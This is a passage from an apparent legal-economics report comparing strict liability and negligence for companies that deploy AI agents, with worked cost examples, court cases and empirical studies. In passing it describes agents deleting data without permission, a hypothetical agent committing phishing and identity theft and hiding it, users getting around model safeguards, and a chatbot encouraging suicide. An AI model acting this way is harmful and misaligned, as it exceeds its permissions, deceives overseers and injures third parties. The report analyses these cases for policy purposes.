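In Shavell's model, the cost of care rises in proportion to activity. That assumption fits human approval, since twice as many tasks need about twice as many approvals. It fits testing badly, because a company can use one set of tests for any number of similar agents. Suppose a testing programme costs $100,000 a year and cuts expected annual harm by $1,500 per agent. A strictly liable company with 75 agents would buy it, because it would save $112,500 in expected liability, but a company with 50 agents would save only $75,000 and would not buy it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the general point that deployers with more agents have more reason to check them, because they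 have more to lose. So when safety measures have large fixed costs, a rule that makes agents scarcer could also make the remaining ones less safe, unless a few large deployers run most of them.

The degree of autonomy is harder to classify as activity or care than the number of agents or tasks. A company that lets an agent work overnight without approval gets more work out of it, which looks like activity, but also supervises it less, which looks like a lack of care. Shavell says activity matters to his argument only because courts leave it out when they decide what counts as due care. By that test, autonomy is partly a matter of care, because a court can fairly easily decide that an agent should have needed permission to delete a database, though it would struggle to decide whether a company should have had 60 agents collecting prices or 40.

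Weil thinks negligence law leaves a serious gap for AI because it covers the precautions a developer takes but not the decision to go ahead with something very dangerous. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model that might do serious harm can count either as too much activity or as a lack of care in the business of releasing models.

Courts do sometimes treat the decision to do something as careless in itself. Shavell points to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which says that driving on a narrow, icy mountain road may be negligent however well the driver handles it, unless there is a very good reason to use the road. A court could say the same of a company that gave an agent unsupervised control of a hospital's live records to save a few minutes of typing. It would be much less likely to object to the 15 agents in the example that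 earn $2,000 to $5,000 a year, because each is useful to its owner and only slightly too dangerous to be worth running. Strict liability removes these agents without a court having to examine them.

### Victims who can protect themselves

In the example, the shops can't protect themselves from agents. Real shops can limit how many requests they accept from one visitor and keep a spare server. Suppose the shops could together spend $30,000 a year on measures that cut the cost of each accident from $10 million to about $3.3 million. The best amount for deployers to spend on care would still be $2,000.

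Under negligence, the shops bear the losses that careful deployers cause, so they buy the protection. Ninety agents run, and the protection cuts expected harm from $270,000 to $90,000. Under strict liability with full compensation, the shops have no reason to buy it because the deployers pay for any harm. Only 75 agents run, but expected harm is $225,000. Society is $127,500 a year worse off than under negligence.

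The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take reasonable care loses the right to compensation. With this defence, the shops buy the protection so that they can still claim compensation. Deployers then expect to pay only $1,000 per agent in damages, so they run 85 agents, which do $85,000 of harm. Society is slightly better off than under negligence, by $2,500 a year. The exemption in Vietnam's AI law for victims who intentionally caused all of the damage would not produce this result, because it doesn't cover a shop that was merely careless.

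The problem is less serious when compensation is incomplete. A shop that expects to lose customers' goodwill, or records that no payment can restore, will protect itself, for example by keeping backups, even if someone else would be liable for the loss.

Some victims can't protect themselves because they don't know that an AI system is involved. Herbosch's examples are a patient whose doctor uses an agent to read scans and a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Leaving the loss with these people doesn't help them avoid it. His argument is weaker for online shops, because a shop can protect itself by limiting requests without knowing whether they come from a badly behaved agent, a human attacker or an ordinary bug.

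Herbosch concludes that unaware victims should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer, but he rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible. He prefers a standard of care that rises with what the deployer knows, so a fully informed deployer in a simple case would face something close to strict liability. This is a sensible way to set the level of care. But a deployer that met the standard would owe nothing for accidents that still happened, so it would have no reason to give up an agent that did slightly more harm than good.

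Victims also choose their activity levels. A shop can decide whether to put its prices online, and the maintainer of a free software project can decide whether to accept contributions from strangers. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on how carefully each side behaved can get both sides' activity right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible when one compensates the other. Both would bear it if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims got nothing, but then liability would no longer compensate victims, which is one of its main purposes.

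Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell uses this choice to explain why the law imposes strict liability for keeping wild animals and for extremely hazardous work, where the injurer is doing something unusual and risky while the victims are going about their ordinary lives. Running an online shop is now an ordinary activity, which favours holding deployers strictly liable when their agents damage a shop.

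Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and AI agents are becoming common. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2019) argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas no matter how dangerous they are. If he is right, strict liability for deployers should depend on how much harm agents cause despite reasonable care, not on how common agents are.

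### Victims who are customers

When the victims are customers, as the rental firms were at PocketOS, they may consider the risk before they buy. In Shavell's example, a restaurant might give its diners food poisoning. For a diner who would receive no compensation, the full price of a meal is the menu price plus the expected cost of falling ill.

Suppose the 100 agents now work for customers, who place the same range of values on the service and bear the $10 million loss if something goes wrong. Competition keeps the price equal to the sellers' costs. The results depend on what the customers know.

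| What customers know | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk from each seller | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm |
| Only the average risk | 50 agents, $500,000 of harm | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm |
| Nothing: they expect no accidents | 100 agents, $1,000,000 of harm | 90 agents, $270,000 of harm | 75 agents, $225,000 of harm |

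Liability is unnecessary when customers are fully informed. A seller that took no care could offer the service for free, but customers would count the $10,000 of expected harm as part of its full price. A careful seller would charge $2,000 and leave $3,000 of expected harm, for a full price of $5,000, so customers would choose it. Strict liability would raise the careful seller's price to $5,000 but leave customers with no uncompensated loss, so the same 75 would buy.

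Customers who expect no accidents are in the same position as strangers, so the results in the bottom row are the same as those for the shops. Contracts are unlikely to help these customers, because they would see a seller's guarantee against losses as paying a higher price for nothing.

Shavell thinks businesses often know the risks of what they buy fairly well, because they buy repeatedly and in quantity. That may be too optimistic for AI agents at the moment. Crane did not realise how much his own company's token could do, so the rental firms could hardly have allowed for it in what they paid him. Herbosch adds that a developer can't fully inform buyers about an agent whose behaviour it can't fully predict. Buyers should get better at judging the risk as they gain experience, which would weaken the case for protecting them with strict liability but not the case for protecting strangers.

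How customers pay also matters. A diner pays for each meal, so a strictly liable restaurant can include each meal's risk in its price. Shavell contrasts this with a lawnmower, which the owner buys once and uses as often as he likes. If the manufacturer pays for all accidents, the owner has no reason to mow less often. An agent sold for a flat monthly fee resembles the lawnmower, while one sold by the task resembles the meal. A strictly liable seller would therefore have good reason to charge by the task, with higher prices for more dangerous tasks.

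In the middle row of the table, customers know that agents are risky in general but can't tell a careful seller from a careless one. Without liability, no seller takes care, because it couldn't charge more for it. Customers therefore assume that every seller is careless, and only the 50 who value the service at more than $10,000 buy it. Either negligence or strict liability would raise the number of agents from 50 to 75 and cut the expected harm from each by 70 percent.

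## Could negligence law do the same job?

The worked example assumes that courts applying negligence know exactly how much each deployer spent on care and never ask whether it should have run the agent. Real courts sometimes ask that, and they often know much less about the deployer's care. If courts examined the decision to run an agent, negligence might remove some of the 15 agents that only strict liability removed in the example. If they can't find out what precautions a deployer took, negligence may not even get deployers to take precautions.

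### Is it careless to run a dangerous system?

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) compares AI companies with a driver who runs over a pedestrian in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking only that a company used established safety techniques. In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard testing before it releases a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

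Weil also describes a case in which the user has done nothing wrong. The user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Reasonable care by the user would neither prevent nor reveal this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Rhode Island's S 358, which Weil helped design, would have made the developer pay in such a case, whereas strict deployer liability would make the user pay.

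Ramakrishnan thinks Weil is wrong about the law, because courts can find an activity negligent if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a weight-loss drug, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company's duty of care may require it to add a warning, strengthen one or take the drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan also cites Lord Reid in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk to others.

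Ramakrishnan thinks juries are unlikely to be more forgiving. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, with no distinction between care and activity. A developer that argued nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no developer that had tried this in a case about dangerous model behaviour; they all said they had taken reasonable precautions. But that finding also supports Weil's argument, because he expects the reasonable-precautions defence to succeed, and victims get nothing when it does.

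### From the drug company to the marketing firm

Weil and Ramakrishnan are mostly arguing about developers, and Ramakrishnan's reply is weaker for an ordinary business that deploys an agent thousands of others also use. He accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route, because society tolerates the risks of ordinary driving. He argues that society doesn't tolerate the release of AI systems that may behave dangerously. A marketing firm that uses an agent to collect prices seems closer to the driver than to the drug company. It also knows much less than a drug company that has run trials, since it may have only the developer's assurances and a few weeks' experience.

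*Bolton v. Stone* itself shows that the principle may achieve little when an accident is unlikely. A ball struck Bessie Stone on the road outside a cricket ground, and she lost her case because batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years. In the worked example, a careful deployer has a 0.03 percent chance of an accident each year. The harm would be far greater than a blow from a cricket ball, but a jury could still decide that a reasonable firm may take such a small risk, and it would be right about 75 of the 90 agents that run under negligence.

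Foreseeability is another obstacle. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and the user can't foresee them all. It predicts that negligence claims against users will become easier as the dangers become better known. That may be true for unusual deployments. But by the time everyone knows the risks of an ordinary office agent, most firms may be using one, and courts may treat its use like driving, which isn't negligent in itself.

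The line between care and activity therefore depends on which questions courts are willing to ask. Ramakrishnan relies on the legal scholar Stephen Gilles, who argued in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992) that many risky decisions can be classed as either. If a court in the worked example could see that an agent was worth $4,000 a year to its owner but cost society $5,000 in care and expected harm, it could call the owner careless for running it. If courts did this reliably, the 15 companies with such agents would give them up, leaving the same 75 agents running as under strict liability.

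To do this, courts would have to know what each agent is worth. Usually only the owner knows, and after an accident the owner has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Courts can also refuse to make the comparison. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a newer version of the summary of American law that Shavell cites, discusses claims that merely making a product is negligent and recognises that courts may have good reasons to reject them without a trial.

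### Care that courts cannot see

Records usually cover permissions and backups, but not whether the person supervising the agent was paying attention. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day may stop reading them, and the log will still show that a person approved each one.

Suppose a court can't tell whether a deployer spent the $2,000 on care. Under negligence law, the victim has to prove carelessness, so the deployer wins. Companies then gain nothing by taking care, so all 100 run their agents without precautions, and expected harm is $1 million a year, the same as with no liability. Strict liability still results in 75 agents and $225,000 of expected harm, because the court doesn't have to decide whether the deployer took care.

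This makes the choice of rule far more important. Strict liability is now worth $562,500 a year more to society than negligence, compared with $22,500 when courts could see everything. Most of the reduction in harm comes from agents being safer rather than from there being fewer of them.

The result depends on what courts do when they are unsure. The costs below are what a deployer expects to pay each year for care and damages.

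| What happens after an accident | Cost with care | Cost without care | Agents running | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court sees care perfectly (negligence) | $2,000 | $10,000 | 90 | $270,000 |
| Victim can prove carelessness 10% of the time | $2,000 | $1,000 | 95 | $950,000 |
| Victim can never prove carelessness | $2,000 | $0 | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| Court blames half of deployers at random | $3,500 | $5,000 | 82 | $246,000 |
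| Strict liability | $5,000 | $10,000 | 75 | $225,000 |

Negligence law can work even when much of the evidence is missing. If courts never blame careful deployers, deployers will take care as long as victims can prove carelessness in more than 20 percent of the accidents it causes. Even a court that guesses gives deployers a reason to take care, because careful deployers have fewer accidents and so are held liable less often. In this example, negligence law fails when courts nearly always give deployers the benefit of the doubt.

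Yao generally wants courts to reconstruct what the human and the agent each decided, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how the two interacted. American courts faced a similar problem with factory goods in the mid-twentieth century. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that they made producers strictly liable because injured people found it so hard to prove negligence. Courts later drifted back towards negligence for design and warnings. The paper considers truly strict liability a workable option for AI, but the history suggests that judges may find it hard to keep questions of fault out of a strict rule.

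### When a malfunction is evidence

Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, which would make negligence easier for victims to establish. If a victim showed that an AI model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The doctrine extends *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets juries infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually results from it.

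Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Ramakrishnan thinks victims need this help partly because independent experts are scarce. Former employees of the big developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and these organisations depend on the developers for access.

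If courts applied the bolder version to deployers, it would work well in the example. Where deployers can easily prove that they took care, 90 careful agents run and do $270,000 of harm. Where they can't, they pay for every malfunction, and the result is the same as under strict liability. Companies take care in both cases, and they have a good reason to keep logs. Society gets at least $540,000 of the $562,500 a year that strict liability would bring. So for clear malfunctions, a modest change to negligence law could bring most of the benefit of strict liability.

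However, a malfunction is weaker evidence of a deployer's carelessness than of a developer's. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the developer probably missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. If an agent deletes a database, the cause could be the deployer's loose permissions, the developer's training or the hosting company's delete command. A court could reasonably blame the deployer when only the deployer could have set the limit the agent needed. Weil's phishing agent has clearly malfunctioned, but that is almost no evidence of whether the user was careful. The user could probably prove that it had been careful, and the victims would have to pursue the developer.

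The doctrine also doesn't help victims whose losses negligence law doesn't cover. Ramakrishnan's example is a sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The developer would normally owe nothing, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is narrow. He would extend that duty to developers whose agents do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if humans did them. One of his precedents, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), fits deployers even better. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known of the danger. A company that keeps using an agent that has lied to customers is in much the same position.

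### What mock jurors do with fault

Negligence also relies on juries to judge fault sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the November 2026 experiment that found some people blaming the AI itself. They use "deployer" for the company that built and runs the AI system, which this report calls the AI company. Their "user" is closer to what this report calls a deployer.

The 199 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In the one most like PocketOS, an electronics seller and a restaurant owner share a server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The system finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old order data, most of which belongs to the seller. The seller had ignored two emails recommending free backups.

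Participants divided the fault first with the AI included and then without it. Before a third round, the researchers taught them rules about who pays, and a calculator showed the financial result of each division.

The AI received some fault in 97 of 389 usable verdicts, including 37 percent of those on the deleted data but only 10 percent of those on a diet plan whose AI company had not contributed to the harm. When the researchers removed the AI, some of its share went to people other than its company in 71 of the 97 verdicts. The victim took on more blame in 23, the user in 31 and both in 17. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because everyone's share rises if participants scale up the remaining percentages. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift in 26 of 95 verdicts. These two calculations give the range of 27 to 73 percent in their headline result.

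Such shifts can reduce the victim's compensation and weaken a deployer's reason to take care. In the deleted-data case, participants assigned an average of 41 percent of the fault to the victim once the AI was excluded. In the worked example, if juries assigned a careless deployer only 15 percent of the fault and it paid only that share, it would expect to pay $1,500 a year, less than the $2,000 cost of taking care.

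Participants were better at judging which party was more at fault than how much more. They had answered questions about whether each party caused the harm and whether that party should and could have prevented it. When their answers made one party look worse than another, they assigned that party at least as much fault as the other 84 percent of the time. When their answers were the same for two parties, they assigned them shares of fault within ten percentage points of each other only 37 percent of the time.

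Some of the payment rules in the third round had thresholds. For example, an AI company with at least 51 percent of the fault might have to pay the user's share too. Participants rarely adjusted their verdicts to get the victim paid. Of 258 verdicts, 10 crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned rules without one. Overall, the threshold rules made a result favouring the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. One participant raised the AI company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51, and justified the change with an assumption about the company's promises that wasn't in the case.

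This is mildly reassuring for the malfunction doctrine, because it suggests that jurors won't often invent fault to help a victim. But the participants didn't deliberate together, and the researchers told them the key facts about precautions, for example, that the AI company could easily have made its system ask before deleting files. In a real trial, the two sides would dispute those facts.

### Reasons not to look for risks

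Changing what victims must prove doesn't solve another problem that Ramakrishnan raises. A company can leave a victim's lawyers with less evidence by not testing its product for dangers. Test records may show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew it could, which can lead to punitive damages.

Strict liability only partly solves this. Victims can get ordinary compensation without showing what the company knew, but punitive damages still depend on that knowledge, and in practice awards for pain and suffering often do too. Evidence of causation becomes even more dangerous to the company, because it is most of what a victim needs to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let people download its model or to run it on its own servers, where it can log their use. Downloads make misuse harder to trace. Under negligence, a jury might hold the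 decision to allow downloads against the developer, but under strict liability the reasons for that decision don't matter.

Deployers face the same temptation with logs. Strict liability depends on tracing agents to their deployers, just as negligence depends on observing the care deployers take. Suppose a shop can identify the deployer after only a quarter of accidents. A strictly liable deployer then expects to pay $2,750 a year per agent with care and $2,500 without it, so it takes none. About 87 agents run and do roughly $870,000 of harm a year.

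A legislature could require deployers to keep logs that link their agents' actions to them. It could also adapt one of Ramakrishnan's proposals for developers: extra damages when a company has failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused. He doubts that such penalties would be enough for the most advanced models and wants regulators to ensure that developers investigate. For ordinary deployers, a logging requirement would probably help a lot.

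Strict liability encourages companies to look for risks privately. Suppose a deployer discovers a precaution, unknown to any court, that costs $500 a year and would prevent $2,000 a year in expected harm. Under strict liability, adopting it saves the deployer $1,500 a year. Under negligence, it saves the deployer nothing if they already take the usual care. Logue likewise argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that liability without fault can, under certain conditions, encourage more safety innovation than negligence. He would limit it to some uses of AI and mostly rely on existing principles for financial and legal advice.

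Under strict liability, though, less of what companies learn may become public. Victims who have to prove negligence look for internal documents, and what they find can damage a company's reputation or prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan thinks many victims would still look for these documents under strict liability, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases the damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege in their suit against OpenAI that the company cut months of planned safety testing to a week.

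### When negligence makes agents too scarce

David Gilo and Ehud Guttel argued in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* (2009) that negligence law can lead to too little activity as well as too much. Some precautions have a fixed cost and are worth buying only above a certain scale. If courts require them only above that scale, a company may stay small to avoid buying them.

The testing programme from the previous section, which costs $100,000 a year and cuts expected harm by $1,500 per agent, is such a precaution. Suppose one company owns all 100 possible agents in the example and already spends $2,000 on care for each one it runs. With 67 or more agents, testing prevents more expected harm than it costs, so a court would consider the company careless if it ran that many without testing. Under negligence, the company earns $710,000 by running 90 tested agents but $752,400 by running 66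 untested ones, so it stops at 66, which do $198,000 of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the company buys the testing because it would otherwise pay for the accidents. It then runs about 82 agents, which cause $123,000 of harm. In this case strict liability makes agents both safer and more numerous, and society is $26,200 a year better off. The effect is probably uncommon, because it requires a company near the threshold and a court that considers how many agents the company runs. A company with three agents would not buy the testing under either rule, and a company with thousands would buy it under both.

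## Would the lost deployments have done more good than harm?

So far the worked example has counted what an agent earns for its deployer and the harm it does to strangers, but not any benefit to strangers. By that count, the 15 agents that run under negligence but not under strict liability do more harm than good. That can change if the agents also help people who don't pay for them, because a strictly liable deployer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

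### Benefits the deployer can't charge for

Suppose each of the 100 possible agents gives other people $3,000 of benefit a year. Care and expected harm still come to $5,000, so an agent is now worth running for society if it earns its deployer more than $2,000. Ninety agents do, the same number that run under negligence. The 15 that strict liability removes earn $3,500 each on average, so each would have been worth $3,500 + $3,000 − $5,000 = $1,500 to society. Strict liability therefore leaves society $22,500 a year worse off than negligence, whereas it left society $22,500 better off when agents gave no benefit to other people.

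Negligence leads to the right number of deployments here only because the external benefit happens to equal the $3,000 of harm that careful deployers don't pay for. Deployers ignore both amounts, so the two errors cancel out, but they wouldn't if the benefit were smaller.

| External benefit per agent | Best number of agents | Society's gain under negligence (90 agents) | Society's gain under strict liability (75 agents) |
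|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75 | $540,000 | $562,500 |
| $1,500 | 82 or 83 | $675,000 | $675,000 |
| $3,000 | 90 | $810,000 | $787,500 |

In this example, negligence does better than strict liability once the external benefit exceeds half of the harm that remains after reasonable care. The more dangerous the agents, the larger that benefit must be to justify negligence. In the earlier variant where the only precaution leaves $7,000 of expected harm, an external benefit of $3,000 makes 70 the best number of agents. Strict liability leads to 55 agents and negligence to 90, and strict liability is better by $17,500 a year.

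Ramakrishnan considers external benefits a powerful objection to strict liability for AI, especially for the general-purpose models behind most agents, because such widely useful technology is likely to help many people who never pay for it. He also quotes the opposite view from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the profits from a dangerous machine can't cover the damage, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That is right if the owner collects all of the machine's benefits, but not if enough of them go to other people.

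How much of an agent's benefit is external depends on the work. Nearly all of it is external for the agent that looks for security flaws in free software. A price-collecting agent may help shoppers find bargains, but most of what they save is money the shops lose, so the savings add little to society's total benefit. In Shavell's example, a railway extends its line to a town, and the townspeople may gain more than the railway earns because it can't charge each passenger what the journey is worth to them.

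Many of the benefits Ramakrishnan has in mind come from building and releasing a model, and one more company using it for office work adds little to them. His objection is therefore weaker against strict liability for deployers than for developers. Herbosch likewise treats external benefits as a problem specific to some AI systems. *The Domain of Torts* argues that tort law already has one set of rules for activities that people carry out for private benefit and another for those that benefit the public.

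### Paying for the benefits separately

Shavell agrees that strict liability alone produces too little of an activity with external benefits. His remedy is a subsidy equal to those benefits. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings the neighbourhood $1,000 of benefit, the firm should pay a net $4,000. It does so under strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy, while a careful firm under negligence pays nothing.

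In the worked example, a strictly liable deployer that receives a $3,000 subsidy for each agent has a net cost of $2,000 per agent, so 90 agents run. This is the same result as under negligence, except that the shops now receive compensation. The state could also change the subsidy if the benefits turned out to be larger or smaller.

But the subsidy would cost $270,000 a year, of which $225,000 would go to the 75 agents that would have run anyway. The 15 agents that run only because of the subsidy would together bring society a net $22,500. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so the scheme would do more harm than good if each dollar raised cost the economy more than about eight cents in this way. Economists usually estimate a higher cost than that. A negligence rule needs no taxes, but it leaves the shops with $270,000 a year in uncompensated losses, so in effect it also subsidises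 deployers, at the expense of whoever their agents harm.

The state would also have to know how large the benefits are. A court can measure harm after an accident because the victim brings a claim, but people who benefit don't come forward to pay. Shavell's *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* argues that a tax on expected harm, such as a pollution tax, gives poor incentives when the state can't account for everything that affects the harm, whereas strict liability only requires courts to measure the harm that occurs. A subsidy for expected benefits would give poor incentives for the same reason as the tax.

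A crude subsidy could still help. Suppose half the agents each bring others $6,000 of benefit and half bring nothing, but the state can't tell them apart and pays $3,000 for each. Ignoring the cost of taxation, society would end up $21,250 a year short of the best possible result, compared with $43,750 under strict liability with no subsidy.

Ramakrishnan also objects that a general subsidy doesn't change how a company wants its model to behave. Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. A developer that would have to pay if the user overdosed has good reason to make the model refuse, however much public money it receives for building models. A strictly liable pharmacy might have its agent refer every such question to a pharmacist. Only a subsidy for giving useful answers would counter this, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create one or that officials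 could run it. Under negligence, by contrast, a court can consider the benefits to other people when it decides whether giving the answer was reasonable.

Weil, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, would direct grants, tax credits and prizes to the kinds of AI that bring external benefits. That seems feasible where the benefit is easy to recognise. Software companies already pay people who report security flaws, and a government could pay for reports of flaws in free software. Targeting subsidies would be much harder for a general-purpose model. An ordinary office agent may bring too little external benefit to need one.

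### What the agent replaces

A company that gives up an agent may still do the task. Suppose each of the 100 companies will collect prices either way, with an agent or with a clerk who uses an older program. Even with reasonable care, the clerk's method causes $6,000 of expected harm a year, twice as much as a careful agent. The agent's value to its deployer is now what the company gains by using it instead of the clerk.

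| Rule | Agents | Clerks | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for both | 90 | 10 | $330,000 |
| Strict liability for agents, negligence for clerks | 75 | 25 | $375,000 |
| Strict liability for both | 100 | 0 | $300,000 |

Making only the agents' deployers strictly liable reduces the harm agents do by $45,000 but increases total harm by the same amount. Anyone who counted only accidents involving AI would call the rule a success. If each clerk did less than $3,000 of harm, total harm would fall instead.

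Ramakrishnan discusses a case in which a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient then dies. If a hospital were strictly liable for such a chatbot's errors but not for its doctors' errors, it might use a doctor even where the chatbot was right more often.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues that no current theory of tort law could justify imposing strict liability only for AI harms. He also thinks the risks vary too much for one rule, since an AI-equipped treadmill is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. His first argument is against treating AI differently, and in the example, applying strict liability to both methods gives the best result. But legislatures are unlikely to make employers pay for every blameless mistake by a clerk just to treat software the same way.

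The comparison with human work is also limited because agents are cheap enough that companies use them for tasks they would never have paid a person to do. An agent that does half as much harm per task as a clerk will do more harm overall if it carries out three times as many tasks. Some agents also work in ways no clerk could, such as collecting prices by sending a shop thousands of requests a minute. The alternative to such an agent is probably an ordinary program, or not collecting the prices at all.

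### What early deployments teach

The first companies to use agents find out how they fail, and others can learn from this for free. Suppose the experience gained from one agent lets 75 other deployers each cut their expected harm by $40 a year. That experience is worth $3,000 a year to people other than the agent's deployer, the same as the external benefit assumed earlier. A rule that removes this agent could leave the others more dangerous than they would otherwise be.

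Companies would learn little about the worst accidents from the 15 agents at issue, though. At a yearly risk of 0.03 percent each, all 15 together would wreck a shop's systems about once in 220 years. Companies could learn much more from them about small errors and near misses, if someone recorded these and shared the information. Strict liability encourages deployers to learn from such incidents, but it may also encourage them to keep what they learn private.

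*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure whether AI is causing fewer problems per use. It compares an index of incidents, built from lawsuits, news reports of incidents, and AI companies' own reports of banned accounts and harmful content, with an index built from measures of usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80 percent over the period. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources.

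This is encouraging but weak evidence of learning from deployment. It rests on three years of data, most of the usage is by consumers, and companies often don't disclose failures. Better models could explain the fall even if deployers learned nothing. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, which a count of incidents can't show.

### Research and new products

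Economists have had to use other industries for evidence on how liability affects innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturing industries with different liability insurance costs between 1984 and 1987. The average level of liability increased research and development intensity (research spending relative to company size) by 15 percent, but very high levels reduced it. The increase was more closely linked to research on products than to research on production methods, which suggests that manufacturers were redesigning what they sold. The study measured spending and new products, so it doesn't show that anyone was safer. It is also better evidence about developers, who can redesign an agent, than about deployers, who mostly can't.

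Doctors are more like deployers, because they choose and use equipment that others make. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2016) examined American states that capped the damages patients could win for pain, suffering and similar losses. Using patent data from 1985 to 2005, they found that medical instrument patents fell by about 14 percent in states with a cap, mostly after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring and testing instruments did not fall. The drop was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue.

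Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make lawsuits less likely, so a cap reduces demand for new devices. If deployers behave the same way, strict liability could increase demand for tools that monitor agents or undo their mistakes.

But some of the care that liability encourages may be wasted. Galasso and Luo cite a study of elderly heart patients by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, who found that limits on liability cut medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantial effects on deaths or complications. So in this case liability made new devices more plentiful, but there is little sign that it made patients safer. Because malpractice law requires proof of negligence, the study shows the effect of larger damages, not of a switch to strict liability.

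Medical implants are a clearer case of scarcity. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied what happened when the American companies that supplied polymers to implant makers suddenly faced more liability risk. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with technologies that didn't depend on these suppliers, while patenting of polymers did not change significantly. A company that sells most of its plastic for other purposes loses little if it stops selling to implant makers. AI developers could likewise stop selling to risky customers if the customers' liability extended to developers. The study measured innovation, so it can't show whether the remaining implants were safer.

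Liability sometimes affects what companies sell more than what they invent. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) matched lawsuits with new products from leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and its competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories, and patenting did not slow. Devices therefore became scarcer, at least for a time, but whether patients lost out depends on whether the missing devices were useful or dangerous. With AI agents, developers could likewise continue their research while deployers put off the uses that had led to lawsuits.

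### Light aircraft and vaccines

American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, many over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and yearly deliveries roughly tripled by 2000 but remained far below 1970s levels. Liability was only part of the reason for the collapse, since recession, high interest rates and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales.

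Planes became less scarce after the reform, and older ones seem to have become safer too. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared planes before and after they reached the age at which owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Pilots resemble deployers in that they decide when to fly and how carefully, but the liability fell on manufacturers. The finding is therefore a reason to avoid making only developers liable, but much weaker evidence about strict liability for deployers. The comparison is also limited because many of the victims were the pilots themselves, not strangers on the ground.

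Childhood vaccines are the best-known example of liability driving useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, American parents sued over brain damage that they believed the whooping cough vaccine had caused. Prices rose, some manufacturers stopped production, and in 1984 a shortage led health officials to advise postponing some booster doses. In 1986, Congress created a scheme that compensates injured children, funded by a tax on each dose. Families don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must apply to the scheme before they can sue.

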